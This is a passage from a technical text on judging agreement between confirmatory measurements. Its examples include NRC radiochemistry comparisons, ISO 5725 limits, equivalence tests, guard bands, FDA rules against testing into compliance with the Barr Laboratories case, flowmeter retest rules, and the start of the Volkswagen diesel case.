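Correcting a conversion can turn a disagreement into an agreement, or a fail into a pass, so an evaluator needs strict conditions for allowing the correction. The Mars and Challenger corrections suggest three conditions.

An evaluator needs documentary or experimental evidence of the error, beyond the fact that correcting it makes the results agree. For Mars Climate Orbiter, the evidence was that the specification required one unit and the program produced another. If one set of results is 4.45 times another, the evaluator has a strong reason to read the specification, but not enough reason to divide by 4.45. Any two numbers will agree if the evaluator can choose the factor between them, so agreement reached that way doesn't confirm the primary measurement.

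The raw data must also be kept, along with the times and instrument settings. The Challenger engineers could estimate the thermometer's error because they had a timeline of the ice team's observations. The ice team's summary gives only corrected trough temperatures, so a reader who doubts the correction cannot redo it from the summary alone.

The same correction must be applied to every result that the error affected, including those that nobody wanted to question. If the Challenger engineers had corrected only the suspicious reading, the right booster's reading would have risen to 21.5°F, the left's would have stayed at 23°F, and the two would have agreed almost perfectly. That false agreement would have hidden a real difference between the boosters. The team had used the same thermometer at the two previous inspections, so any readings they took before it settled on those occasions need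 correcting too.

A correction can add uncertainty. Converting pounds of force to newtons adds practically none, because the factor is fixed by definition. The correction for the unsettled thermometer was uncertain by 2.5°F, the correction for the right booster's surface by 2.0°F, and the instrument itself by 1.0°F. The engineers combined these by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 3.4°F. Any later comparison should use this combined uncertainty.

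An evaluator cannot correct every mismatch by conversion. No formula converts the new stud's stretch into the old stud's, and a temperature reading cannot be adjusted for the time it was taken unless the evaluator knows how the temperature changed. If the evaluator cannot make the two results comparable, neither can confirm or contradict the other, and the evaluator needs a new test under matched conditions.

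## How large a difference counts as disagreement

Two results will rarely be identical, even after an evaluator has made them comparable, so the evaluator needs an agreement band to tell an ordinary difference from a discrepancy. The band can be based on how much the measurements normally scatter or on how large an error is acceptable for the safety decision. These approaches often produce different bands, because a difference can be too large to attribute to chance but too small to affect the decision.

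### Bands based on uncertainty

The most direct method divides the difference by its own standard uncertainty. If results x1 and x2 have standard uncertainties u1 and u2, then

z = |x1 − x2| / √(u1² + u2²)

If both tests measured the same value and their errors are independent and normally distributed, z exceeds 1.96 only 5% of the time. Evaluators therefore often treat a z above about 2 as a discrepancy. According to its *Confirmatory Measurements Program*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used z in 1973 as part of its test for comparing radioactivity measurements, but later printed it only as extra information.

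Organisers of laboratory comparisons often use the E_n number:

E_n = (x1 − x2) / √(U1² + U2²)

Here U is the expanded uncertainty, usually twice the standard uncertainty, and the results agree if E_n lies between −1 and 1. With that factor of two, E_n is half of z with the sign kept, so the two rules are almost identical. An evaluator who mistakes expanded uncertainties for standard ones will calculate a z half as large as it should be.

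Both formulas assume that laboratories state their uncertainties completely and honestly. Understating uncertainty makes a laboratory's results more likely to count as disagreeing with others, while overstating it can hide real disagreement. The Radiological and Environmental Sciences Laboratory (RESL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, therefore grades the reported uncertainty as well as the result in its comparisons, and does not accept a claimed uncertainty below 2%.

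The formulas also assume that the two tests share no errors. Suppose two laboratories each report an uncertainty of 5 units, made up of 4 from a calibration standard that both use and 3 from independent causes (4² + 3² = 5²). The shared error shifts both results equally and cancels in the difference, so the difference should have a standard deviation of 3√2, or 4.2. The formula for z uses 7.1 instead. If the results are 12 units apart, the correct z is 2.8, but the formula gives 1.7, which makes the results seem to agree.

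An evaluator who knows how much error the two measurements share can correct the width of the band by subtracting twice the covariance, here 2 × 4², from the sum under the square root. However, only a test with a different standard or method can reveal the shared error itself.

### Repeatability and reproducibility limits

ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, takes the scatter from an experiment instead of from each laboratory's own estimate. Several laboratories measure the same material by the same method. Their results give a repeatability standard deviation, s_r, and a reproducibility standard deviation, s_R. The limits for the difference between two single results are

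r = 2.8 s_r (same laboratory, unchanged conditions)
R = 2.8 s_R (different laboratories)

The factor of 2.8 comes from the same reasoning as z. The difference between two equally precise results has a standard deviation √2 times that of either one, and 1.96 × √2 is about 2.8. Two sound results should therefore differ by no more than the limit about 95% of the time.

Suppose s_r is 0.3 and the laboratories' biases have a standard deviation of 0.4, so s_R is 0.5. The repeatability limit is then 0.84 and the reproducibility limit is 1.40. A difference of 1.0 between two results warrants an investigation if both came from the same laboratory, but not if they came from different laboratories.

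If each laboratory reports the mean of nine results, the limit for the difference between the means falls only from 1.40 to about 1.15, because averaging doesn't reduce a laboratory's bias.

These limits apply only if both laboratories work as well as those in the experiment and test similar material. They do not account for bias in the method itself, because every laboratory in the experiment would have shared it.

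### Bands based on the safety need

Unlike these formulas, a well-chosen fixed band reflects what the result is for. The containment rule's band of 0.25 La is an example. RESL accepts results within 20% of its reference value, accepts them with a warning between 20% and 30%, and rejects them beyond that. In one comparison of radioactive zinc in vegetation, the reference value was 7.40 becquerels per sample, so RESL would not reject a result between 5.18 and 9.62. Of the 39 laboratories that reported a value, 37 had acceptable results.

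A fixed band works only if the measurements are precise enough that their differences usually stay inside it. If two laboratories each have an independent standard uncertainty of 10%, their results will differ by more than 20% about one time in six, even if neither has made a mistake. The evaluator then has to improve the measurements or expect many pointless investigations.

It is better to set the required precision from the dose or release limit at the outset. The NRC's *Quality Assurance for Radiological Monitoring Programs* (2007) recommends this for measurements around nuclear sites. Planners may specify how much uncertainty is tolerable at some fraction of the limit. That fraction should be small enough that the operator can still act before reaching the limit.

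### The NRC's confirmatory measurements

Nuclear plants release small amounts of radioactivity in water and air, and their operators use measurements of these releases to estimate the public's exposure. Under the confirmatory measurements programme, NRC inspectors checked whether a plant's laboratory could measure the releases accurately. The plant analysed a sample with its usual staff and equipment. The inspectors then compared the result with one that the NRC's own laboratory or RESL obtained from the same sample or from the other part of a split sample.

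The NRC's *Quality Assurance and Confirmatory Measurements for In-Plant Radiochemical Analysis*, issued in 1985, bases the verdict on two numbers:

Resolution = NRC value / standard uncertainty of the NRC value
Ratio = plant value / NRC value

| Resolution | Ratios that count as agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | 0.4 to 2.5 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| 8 to 15 | 0.6 to 1.66 |
| 16 to 50 | 0.75 to 1.33 |
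| 51 to 200 | 0.80 to 1.25 |
| Above 200 | 0.85 to 1.18 |

The band of results that count as agreement narrows as the NRC's measurement becomes more precise, but much more slowly than a purely statistical band would. At a resolution of 200, a plant's result can be 25% higher than the NRC's, a difference of 50 of the NRC's standard uncertainties, and still count as agreement. The NRC based the limits partly on experience and partly on the accuracy the programme required.

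A wide band is easier to defend here because the NRC's stated uncertainty covers only counting statistics, the scatter from the randomness of radioactive decay. It excludes errors in calibration and sampling, and the comparison doesn't use the plant's uncertainty. The steps in the table are harder to defend, since a ratio of 1.30 counts as agreement at a resolution of 50 but as disagreement at 51.

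In one set of results, the NRC compared a plant's tritium measurements with its own on eight samples. (Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen.) Three of the pairs, in picocuries per litre, show how the table differs from a statistical test:

| Plant | NRC | Resolution | Ratio | z | NRC verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,670 ± 241 | 2,620 ± 230 | 11 | 1.78 | 6.2 | Disagreement |
| 4,220 ± 235 | 3,480 ± 230 | 15 | 1.21 | 2.25 | Agreement |
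| 121,000 ± 1,720 | 115,000 ± 600 | 191 | 1.05 | 3.3 | Agreement |

The z values treat each ± figure as one standard deviation, which was the programme's usual practice, although this particular sheet doesn't specify it.

The last pair has a z of 3.3. If counting were the only source of error, a z that large would occur about once in a thousand comparisons, so the two laboratories almost certainly did differ. But they differed by only 5%, and adding a calibration uncertainty of 3% to each result would reduce z to 1.1. The middle pair has a smaller z, but its percentage difference is about four times as large. Because z rises with the precision of the measurements as well as the size of the difference, ranking the pairs by z would draw attention to the wrong one.

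Another pair on the sheet, 14,300 against about 15,700, also counted as agreement, although its z was 3.1. Four of the eight pairs have a z above 2, whereas counting error alone should put about one in twenty above that value. An omission from the stated uncertainties is a more likely explanation than faults in half of the measurements. With the uncertainties as stated, a limit of 2 on z would have given the inspectors four discrepancies to investigate instead of one.

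Whether a difference matters depends on the decision. The US limit for tritium in drinking water is 20,000 picocuries per litre, which is a useful reference point even though these samples were not necessarily drinking water. In all eight pairs, both results fall on the same side of that limit, so even the pair that disagreed, 4,670 against 2,620, would not have changed a decision based on it. The NRC, however, was deciding whether to trust the plant's laboratory, and a 78% difference is relevant to that at any concentration.

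### What inspectors did after a disagreement

Under the 1985 procedure, inspectors should repeat the comparison during the inspection if practical. If the results still disagree, remedial action should follow. The plant may review its calibration, look for faults in its methods and calculations, or analyse a prepared sample from RESL. RESL may also reanalyse the original sample, which is sensible because the NRC's value could be the wrong one.

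The NRC's *Report No. 50-271/91-25* (1991), on an inspection of Vermont Yankee, shows that a marginal disagreement can have an identifiable cause. The plant measured 3.43 units of barium-140 in reactor water and the NRC measured 2.55, a ratio of 1.345, just over the limit of 1.33. The inspectors found that the plant had used 20% for the gamma abundance (the share of decays that emit the gamma ray being counted), while the NRC had used 25%. With the NRC's value, the plant's result fell to 2.74, which agreed with the NRC's.

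This was partly luck. The different constants account for a factor of 1.25, which is within the band. The remaining difference of about 7%, which could easily have been scatter, pushed the ratio over the limit. If it had gone the other way, the comparison would have counted as an agreement and the inspectors might never have looked at the constant.

They did find another error that the band had missed. All nine of the plant's measurements of radioactive gas counted as agreeing with the NRC's, but they were 13% to 32% higher. One xenon result was about 36 combined standard deviations from the NRC's. Random scatter alone would put all nine results on the same side only once in 256 times. For one type of container, the inspectors found that the bias arose because the plant had calibrated its detector with a water standard instead of a gas one. For another, the plant had used a simulated gas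 standard but had somehow obtained the same calibration curve as with water. The NRC noted that the errors were conservative, meaning that the plant had overstated its radioactivity. The plant agreed to buy a new standard for the first container and review the calibration of the second.

Inspectors found a similar problem at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, according to the NRC's *Reports No. 50-315/87030(DRSS); 50-316/87030(DRSS)* (1987). A gas sample produced two disagreements, and the plant's results seemed to be biased high. The inspectors took a second sample and compared the results using a newly certified calibration of their own. All six results agreed, but five were still high by about as much as before. The inspectors continued to pursue the bias, and the plant agreed to recalibrate. The report's total of 74 agreements out of 75 includes the second gas sample but not the two disagreements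 from the first.

Some disagreements had simpler causes. An NRC inspector found that one plant had tried to measure strontium-89 without calibrating its detector. Others had no known cause. Vermont Yankee's result for iron-55 in a 1988 sample was almost 16 times the NRC's. The inspectors suspected a badly split sample or interference from other substances, but could not tell which, so they split a new sample. Even the higher result would not have put the plant over its release limits.

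### How a poor test confirms almost anything

When a measurement is less precise, a larger difference counts as agreement under the NRC's table, and under z and E_n as well. Suppose the NRC had measured the first tritium sample less precisely and reported 2,620 ± 400. The resolution would have fallen from 11 to about 7 and the upper limit would have risen to 2.0, so the ratio of 1.78 would have counted as agreement and the plant would have passed.

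*PBRF Laboratory Quality Assurance Report* (Case and Stoner, 2009) describes a more extreme case from 2008 at NASA's Plum Brook Reactor Facility in Ohio. Two tritium results for the same water were 1.00 and 0.40 picocuries per millilitre. The first had an uncertainty of ±1.00 at two standard deviations, so the water might have contained no tritium. With a resolution of 2.0 and a ratio of 2.5, the results counted as agreement.

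An imprecise test can also miss a bias in routine measurements. Chemists for WSRC, which ran measurements at the Savannah River nuclear site, checked their tritium counter by adding known amounts of tritium to water samples. After they replaced a failed light sensor, the counter may have overstated tritium by up to 20%. They could not see this bias in the routine results because the counting uncertainty was more than 20%.

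One remedy is to record "no comparison" when the resolution is too low, as the criteria in the Vermont Yankee report do for any resolution below 4. The 1985 procedure instead allows ratios from 0.4 to 2.5. "No comparison" is the better rule because it doesn't credit the plant with an agreement that the test was too weak to establish.

A stricter remedy is to make the evaluator show that the difference is small. If D is the largest difference that the decision can tolerate, the evaluator accepts the confirmation only if

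|x1 − x2| + 1.64 √(u1² + u2²) ≤ D

The left-hand side is roughly the largest true difference in the direction of the observed gap that is plausible given the data. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. It reverses the incentive, because a more uncertain measurement now makes confirmation harder.

If D is 20% of the NRC's value, the NRC's test confirms the plant's result for the pair of 121,000 and 115,000, because the left-hand side is 7.8%, even though z is 3.3. Another sample on the same sheet gave 1,080 ± 194 and 1,060 ± 210. Those results are only 2% apart and z is 0.07, but the left-hand side is 46%, so they can't rule out a difference more than twice as large as D.

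An evaluator can use the same reasoning to work out in advance how small the confirmatory test's uncertainty must be. To have a 95% chance of detecting a true difference of D with a limit of 1.96 on z, the combined standard uncertainty must be no more than D/3.6. If a difference of 1,000 picocuries matters and the plant's uncertainty is 240, the confirmatory test's uncertainty must be 140 or less. The NRC's uncertainty of 230 would have given an 85% chance of detecting that difference.

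### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Many people compare two results by drawing a 95% confidence interval around each and checking whether the intervals overlap. It's a tempting shortcut, but it misses real differences. Two 95% intervals overlap whenever

|x1 − x2| < 1.96 (u1 + u2)

The overlap rule counts two results as disagreeing only if their 95% intervals don't overlap. Their difference must therefore exceed 1.96 (u1 + u2), where u1 and u2 are the standard uncertainties. The proper limit is 1.96 √(u1² + u2²), which is always smaller. If the two uncertainties are equal, the overlap rule doesn't count a difference as disagreement until z, the difference divided by √(u1² + u2²), reaches 2.77 instead of 1.96.

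The tritium pair with a z of 2.25 falls in that gap. The plant's interval runs from 3,759 to 4,681 and the NRC's from 3,029 to 3,931. They overlap by 172 picocuries, so the overlap rule finds no difference, although counting scatter would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. When the true difference is three combined standard deviations, the usual limit on z detects it 85% of the time and the overlap rule only 59%.

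The opposite shortcut, checking whether one result lies inside the other's interval, ignores the first result's uncertainty. For two equally precise tests with no true difference between them, it would produce a false disagreement about 17% of the time.

### Guard bands near an acceptance limit

Two results can agree and still be too close to the limit to show that the item is safe, so evaluators need a guard band as well as an agreement band.

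For an upper legal limit T, a guard band of width w lowers the acceptance limit to T − w. The width is normally a multiple of the standard uncertainty u, so w = ku. With k = 1.64, the probability that an accepted item's true value is over the limit is at most 5%, compared with the 2.3% given earlier for k = 2. Both figures assume a normal distribution and no useful earlier information about the item. The OIML guide calls this guarded acceptance. It also describes guarded rejection, in which the evaluator rejects an item only if the reading is above T + w, as in the nandrolone test.

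An evaluator who applied both would have a zone from T − w to T + w in which a reading justifies neither decision. It makes sense to pay for a confirmatory test when a reading falls in that zone. No formula can set the zone's width, because it depends on which mistake is worse. ILAC, the international body for laboratory accreditation, notes that no single decision rule suits every kind of test.

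A guard band makes it much less dangerous for results to straddle the acceptance limit, though it doesn't prevent this. In the earlier mercury example, the legal limit was 10, the standard uncertainty 0.5 and the guarded limit 9. Results of 8.8 and 9.3 fall on opposite sides of 9, but their mean is 9.05, and if the errors are independent, the probability that the true value exceeds 10 is only about 0.4%. The evaluator still needs a rule for deciding such cases, but neither decision is likely to release water that exceeds the legal limit.

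The guard band must also cover any error that the agreement band allows. The OIML guide assumes that the laboratory has already corrected every significant systematic error it knows of, so a guard band based on stated uncertainty does not cover an unknown bias. Under the NRC's table, a plant's result at a resolution of 100 may be 20% below the NRC's and still agree. A plant whose laboratory had passed the comparison could therefore report 16,000 when the true concentration was 20,000. An operator who relied on that laboratory to stay below 20,000 would need an acceptance limit of 16,000 or less. A guard band of two standard uncertainties, at the 1.4% that the plant claimed for its most precise tritium result, would set the limit at about 19,400.

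### Why the band has to come before the results

The tritium pair of 4,220 and 3,480 can pass or fail depending on which reasonable rule the evaluator picks:

| Rule | Figure for this pair | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| z no greater than 2 | 2.25 | Discrepancy |
| E_n between −1 and 1 | 1.13 | Discrepancy |
| Fixed band of 20% | 21% | Discrepancy |
| Fixed band of 30% | 21% | Agreement |
| Overlap of 95% intervals | Overlap of 172 | Agreement |
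| NRC table | 1.21, limit 1.66 | Agreement |

An evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing these results is choosing the verdict. Even an honest evaluator can do this, because there is a reasonable argument for each rule, and the argument for the convenient one will seem a little stronger.

The same problem affects the pair that disagreed. An earlier version of the NRC's table had a category called "possible agreement", which the NRC treated as acceptable. For tritium in liquid at a resolution between 8 and 16, that category covered ratios from 0.5 to 2.0. The pair's ratio of 1.78 would therefore have been acceptable, even though it was six standard deviations from agreement.

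The earlier version at least fixed its wider limits in advance for each type of analysis. The criteria that the NRC attached to the D.C. Cook report were looser. Under them, differences in equipment and technique "may be factored into the acceptance criteria", with a note on the data sheet, and the results table has a symbol for relaxed criteria. Such differences sometimes explain a discrepancy well. But if an inspector widens the band to allow for them, the discrepancy counts as an agreement, and nobody has a reason to check whether the explanation is true.

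The NRC's 2007 guidance recommends setting acceptance criteria before anyone collects data. The plan for a confirmatory test should state the formula and the limit, which errors the uncertainties include, how much error the two tests share, and how precise the confirmatory test must be before its agreement counts. If the evaluator later finds that the band was badly chosen, they can change it for the next comparison, but they should still report this one against the original band.

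## Investigating a discrepancy and limiting retests

An evaluator who finds a discrepancy has to look for its cause. The reactor containment rule requires this but does not specify a method. The fullest written procedure is the FDA's guidance on failing test results in drug manufacturing, issued in 2006 and revised in May 2022.

The procedure begins with an out-of-specification (OOS) result, which is one outside the limits for the product. A disagreement between tests usually follows, because almost any laboratory that gets a failing result will want to test again. Federal regulations require the company to investigate every OOS result, even if it has already rejected the batch, because the same fault may have affected other batches. Most of the individual steps in the procedure are recommended rather than required.

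### Retracing the laboratory's work

The analyst should check the data against the limits before discarding any solutions, and keep the solutions if they are stable. Suppose an analyst grinds 20 tablets into powder, weighs out a portion, dissolves the drug, dilutes the solution and injects it into a chromatograph. The result is 89.5% of the labelled dose, just below the permitted range of 90% to 110%. The laboratory can repeat the work from the injection, then from the dilution, and so on back through the earlier steps until the result changes.

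| Starting point of the repeat | Likely source of the error if the result rises to 99% |
|---|---|
| The same diluted solution | The instrument |
| A new dilution of the original solution | The dilution |
| A new portion of the same powder | The weighing or dissolving |
| New tablets from the batch | The original sample, or a batch of uneven quality |

If someone has discarded the solutions, the laboratory has to start again from the powder. A result of 99% would then suggest that something went wrong between preparing the original solutions and printing the result, but it would not show which step was at fault.

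Under the FDA's guidance, the laboratory supervisor should begin without assuming a cause. The supervisor goes through the method with the analyst, examines the raw data, checks the calculations, instruments, reference standards and solvents, and compares the method's performance with its past record. Sometimes these checks cast doubt on more than one result. For example, if a tablet releases more drug when the analyst extracts it a second time, the first result was too low, but the company must also ask whether the method ever extracts all of the drug.

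An analyst who spills a solution should record the spill immediately. The FDA adds that analysts should not finish a test they already expect to invalidate just to see the result. Otherwise, an analyst could wait for the result and report the spill only if the test failed.

### Widening the inquiry to production

If the laboratory finds no error in its own work, the company's quality unit, the department that approves or rejects batches, takes over the investigation. It reviews the manufacturing records with the production, maintenance and engineering staff, looks for earlier occurrences of the problem, and considers batches the company has already sold. For a sold batch of an approved drug, the company has three working days to either show that the failing result is invalid or send the FDA an alert.

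If this review confirms the failure and finds its cause, the company may reject the batch and stop investigating it, but must continue its inquiry into other batches.

It makes sense to examine the laboratory first, because solutions may spoil while investigators review production records. But this order also suits the company, because only a laboratory error would save the batch, which gives investigators a motive to find one and stop there. The FDA counters this by requiring a full investigation whenever the evidence of laboratory error is unclear.

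### Why the number of retests must be fixed beforehand

The FDA defines a retest as a test of another portion of the original sample. A retest should have a purpose, such as checking a suspected dilution error, and often a second analyst at least as experienced as the first should perform it. The company must state the maximum number of retests in a written procedure. That number can depend on how variable the method is, but not on the results so far. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the last permitted retest, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

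FDA inspectors have found companies that repeated a test until it passed and then disregarded the failures, a practice the agency calls "testing into compliance". If a defective item has an 80% chance of failing each test, independently of the other tests, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing five in a row, and therefore a 67% chance of passing at least once. With ten tests, that chance rises to 89%. Even an item with a 99% chance of failing each test will probably pass at least once in 100 tests.

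Repeated testing also makes a pass weaker evidence that an item is sound. Suppose a sound item passes 95% of the time and a defective one 20%. If a laboratory tests once, a pass is 4.75 times as likely for a sound item as for a defective one (0.95 / 0.2). If it tests up to five times and reports the first pass, the ratio falls to about 1.5. A customer who sees only the passing result can't tell which procedure the laboratory used.

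The company needs to limit the number of retests and also decide how many of them must pass. The table shows the chance that each rule will clear an item that has already failed once.

| Rule for clearing the item | Defective item | Sound item |
|---|---|---|
| Any pass in up to four retests | 59% | Almost 100% |
| Passes in both of two retests | 4% | 90% |
| Passes in all of seven retests | 0.001% | 70% |

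The strictest rule often rejects sound items, but much less often if the method is precise. A sound item that failed only one test in 200 would pass all seven retests 97% of the time. The calculation assumes independent errors, so it does not hold for a biased method.

### When the laboratory finds no error

If the investigation clearly identifies a laboratory error, the retest result replaces the original, though the company must keep the original data and explain what happened. If the investigation finds no laboratory or calculation error, the FDA sees "no scientific basis for invalidating initial OOS results in favor of passing retest results". The company should then report every result, passing or failing, and consider them all when deciding whether to release the batch.

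Taking a new sample is a bigger step than a retest because it changes what the laboratory tests. The company may do so if the evidence suggests that the original sample did not represent the batch. For example, several portions of a supposedly uniform powder might give widely different results even though the analyst made no mistake. The laboratory should test the new sample by the same validated method. If the sampling method was inadequate, the company has to develop a better one.

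Averaging is another way to make a failure disappear. With limits of 90% and 110%, the FDA gives two sets of results that both average 90%:

- 89, 90 and 91. The retests tend to confirm the original failure.
- 80, 85 and 105. The results vary so much that they may not be reliable.

The company should therefore judge each result individually and never average the original failure with the retests. It may average the results from two or three injections of one solution if the written method always requires this and limits how much those results may differ, because the injections together make up a single test.

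Outlier tests use statistics to identify values unusually far from the rest. They cannot show why a value is extreme, so the FDA does not let companies use them to invalidate chemical test results. For biological tests, whose results vary much more, a company may exclude an outlier from the calculation if its written procedures specified the outlier test in advance. Outlier tests are not appropriate when a company is measuring variation between tablets, since an extreme value may be an accurate measurement of a bad tablet.

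An investigation can end without identifying a cause. The FDA describes a batch that first measured 89.5% and then gave seven retest results between 98.8% and 99.1%. The laboratory found no error, the production records showed nothing unusual, the process had a good history, and other tests of the batch agreed with the retests. The quality unit might reasonably release this batch after weighing the failing result against the other evidence, without invalidating that result. The FDA advises the unit to err on the side of caution.

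The retests have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the first result of 89.5 is nearly 90 standard deviations below their mean, which ordinary scatter cannot explain. Something must have happened to the first test or to the portion of powder it used, and the company is inferring that whatever happened had nothing to do with the quality of the batch. If the company concludes that the cause lay outside manufacturing, it must also investigate why the laboratory failed to detect that cause.

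Once the company rejects the batch, it may retest without limit to find the cause, because it can no longer use a passing result to release the batch.

### United States v. Barr Laboratories

Much of this procedure goes back to the US government's dispute with the drug manufacturer Barr Laboratories. FDA inspectors had criticised Barr since 1989 for not investigating bad results or explaining its retests, and the government sued in 1992. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc*, the federal judge, Wolin (1993), found that Barr had rejected failing results simply because the retests passed. In microbiology, it had discarded the first result without evaluating it. At best, Barr had carried out some investigations without documenting them.

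By the time of the hearings, Barr had a more respectable procedure. When a batch failed a chemical test, the laboratory investigated, and if it found no error, two other analysts retested the sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged the three results and released the batch if the average also passed.

Results of 89, 91 and 91 would have passed under this procedure, with an average of 90.3 against a lower limit of 90. But if the method has a standard deviation of 1, a gap of two points is ordinary scatter, and the 89 is as credible as either 91. Without other information about the batch, there would be about a 28% chance that its true value was below 90. Wolin ruled that Barr could not rely on this procedure. Barr's own statistician had testified that a company cannot discard a failing result because two retests passed. Barr argued that other companies did the same, but Wolin answered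 that industry practice also had to comply with the regulations.

The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held that a company may retest only after it has begun an investigation, and that more retesting is needed when the investigation is inconclusive than when it finds an obvious analyst error. Retesting could not go on "ad infinitum", so the company's procedure had to specify when testing would stop, and the company had to reject the batch if the results were still unsatisfactory. The court set no number of retests, but in a footnote it drew on an inspector's testimony that passing three of four tests or five of six would not be enough to overcome a failure, while passing seven of eight possibly would.

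The court rejected the government's argument that one failing result is enough to fail a batch unless the company can invalidate that result. It called this position extreme because a single bad tablet in a million would then fail the batch, and it left room for scientific judgment.

The ruling quickly changed how the FDA inspected laboratories. According to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*, the agency sent a summary to its district offices and wrote parts of the decision into its inspection guide. The later guidance cites the case to support its ban on using outlier tests to invalidate chemical results. In the FDA's example of a batch that a company might release, one test fails and seven pass. These results match the court's footnote, probably not by coincidence.

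The guidance is stricter than the ruling in one respect. The court wrote of passing retests "overcoming" a failure, after which the result no longer counted as a failure. Under the guidance, a failing result remains valid no matter how many retests pass, unless the company shows what caused it.

Barr later agreed to a consent order covering the drugs it wanted to reintroduce. Pink Sheet reported that Barr had to send the FDA every failing result, including those whose cause was inconclusive, unless it had clearly documented a laboratory error.

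### Errors that leave no trace

Companies can fairly object that some real errors leave no evidence. An analyst who misreads a scale doesn't know it, and a contaminated flask may be clean by the time anyone looks at it. Barr's witnesses made this argument, and Wolin agreed that it was unrealistic to expect a company to always be able to determine and document the cause of an analyst's error.

He did not accept it as a reason to skip the investigation. He also required Barr to keep unexplained failures in the studies it used to show that its manufacturing processes worked. Barr could leave out only the results an investigation had traced to an analyst's or operator's error. A company might therefore release one batch despite an unexplained failure, but if it kept doing so, the failures would accumulate in its records.

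Those records also help show whether a laboratory is blaming untraceable errors too often. It can measure how often it makes such errors by testing samples of known strength without telling the analysts which ones they are. Suppose it gets an inexplicably low reading once in 1,000 of these tests, and it runs 500 ordinary tests a year. It should expect one untraceable error every two years. If it blames four failures on such errors in a single year, the explanation is hard to believe, because that many would occur by chance only about once in 600 years.

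Errors that cannot be traced must also cause some false passes, so a company that considers them only after a failure is as one-sided as a laboratory that retests only its failures.

### A flowmeter test that allows the user to ignore a failure

Some manufacturers let users disregard an unexplained failure. Emerson's Micro Motion brand makes flowmeters in which liquid or gas runs through vibrating tubes. A built-in test measures the stiffness of the tubes, which changes if they corrode or erode. By default, the meter passes if the result is within 4% of the factory value. Micro Motion's *Configuration and Use Manual* tells users who get a failure to run the test again immediately. If the meter then passes, the manual says the first result "can be ignored".

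The argument for this rule is that damage such as a corroded tube doesn't go away in a few minutes, so a badly damaged meter should fail both times. If the test detects such damage 99% of the time, allowing one repeat raises the chance of missing it from 1% to only 2%. The rule is much harder to defend if the test detects the damage 80% of the time, because a repeat then raises the chance of a miss from 20% to 36%.

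The test also takes only about 90 to 140 seconds on one current model, and users can schedule it as often as once an hour, according to Emerson's *Micro Motion 1600 Transmitters with Configurable Inputs and Outputs* (2024). If one test misses the damage, a later one will probably find it, whereas a drug company can't rely on a later test once patients have taken the tablets.

However, the meter should already have screened out the most obvious harmless cause of a failure, an unstable process, because it is supposed to abort the test instead of reporting a failure when the temperature or flow is too unsteady. Micro Motion also expects a sound meter to pass every time. A reported failure is therefore more informative, and ignoring it is harder to justify.

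Engineers who ignore failures can also miss an early warning. Suppose slow corrosion has changed a tube's stiffness by 3.8%, and the test has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The meter will fail about one test in six and usually pass the repeat. An engineer who records the failures will see them become more frequent, but one who ignores them may notice nothing until the meter fails twice in a row.

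The repeat test may be run under different settings. In the manual for another model, Emerson tells users whose meter kept measuring during the first test to change that setting before the second. If the meter then passes, the setting may have caused the failure. Users could check by switching it back and retesting, but Emerson allows them to ignore the failure without this check.

Emerson's other instructions vary. Standiford's *Recommended Calibration Practices for Micro Motion Coriolis meters* (2018), the company's official recommendation for meters that must comply with certain gas-industry standards, tells users to repeat a failed test twice. If all three tests fail, it calls for a wet calibration, in which the user compares the meter with a reference while fluid flows through it. Emerson's *Smart Meter Verification* (2020) tells users to contact the company or its representatives after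 a failure. It also describes a cause of failure that repeating the test would not remove. Newer software uses the first test as a reference, so a sound meter may fail later tests if someone ran the first one on a workbench instead of under normal operating conditions.

The 2024 manual has the best procedure. After a failure under stable conditions, the user should check the sensor by another method, save the results and contact the factory.

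Repeating a test is least useful when the test cannot detect the fault at all. Emerson Automation Experts reports that, combined with checks of the signal loop and the temperature sensor, the built-in test finds 91% of dangerous faults that would otherwise go undetected and a wet calibration finds 99%. The rule is therefore reasonable for a routine health check, provided the user allows only one repeat and records both results, but for a meter that triggers an emergency shutdown, a failure should lead to a different kind of test.

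### Plausible, demonstrated and corrected causes

Investigators often say they have "found the cause" of a discrepancy when they have only identified a possible one. A plausible cause is one that could have happened and would have produced an error of the right size and direction. In the tablet example, a dilution error is easy to imagine, but to turn 99% into 89.5% the analyst would have had to fill a 100-millilitre flask with almost 111 millilitres, which is far enough above the mark to make this explanation doubtful. A plausible cause justifies a further test but does not invalidate the original result.

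A cause is demonstrated when evidence shows that it occurred in this test and was large enough to matter. If the original diluted solution still measures 89.5%, but a new dilution of the same stock measures 99%, the laboratory has good evidence of a dilution error. The FDA allows a company to invalidate a result only after "the observation and documentation of a test event" that can reasonably explain it. This standard does not require certainty, but it does require evidence specific to the test, so it is not enough to show that other analysts sometimes make dilution errors.

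A cause is corrected when someone has removed it and the discrepancy no longer appears under the conditions that first produced it. This result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. A laboratory that changes the analyst, the solvent and the instrument together may get a good result without learning which of them caused the discrepancy. A correction can also be incomplete, as with the barium results at Vermont Yankee, which still differed by about 7% after the constant was corrected. The evaluator should therefore compare the change the explanation predicts with the change that occurs.

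### Volkswagen's explanations for its diesel emissions

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and measured their emissions on the road. The US limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Yet both Volkswagens met the limit in a California Air Resources Board laboratory, where they ran on rollers through the certification driving cycle. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation for the Volkswagens' high readings.

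The road and laboratory tests did not measure the same quantity. Hills, traffic and hard acceleration can all raise a car's emissions, so some difference was to be expected. Volkswagen plausibly attributed the high readings to technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It also offered a correction in December 2014, when it announced a recall of about 500,000 cars in the United States for a software update.

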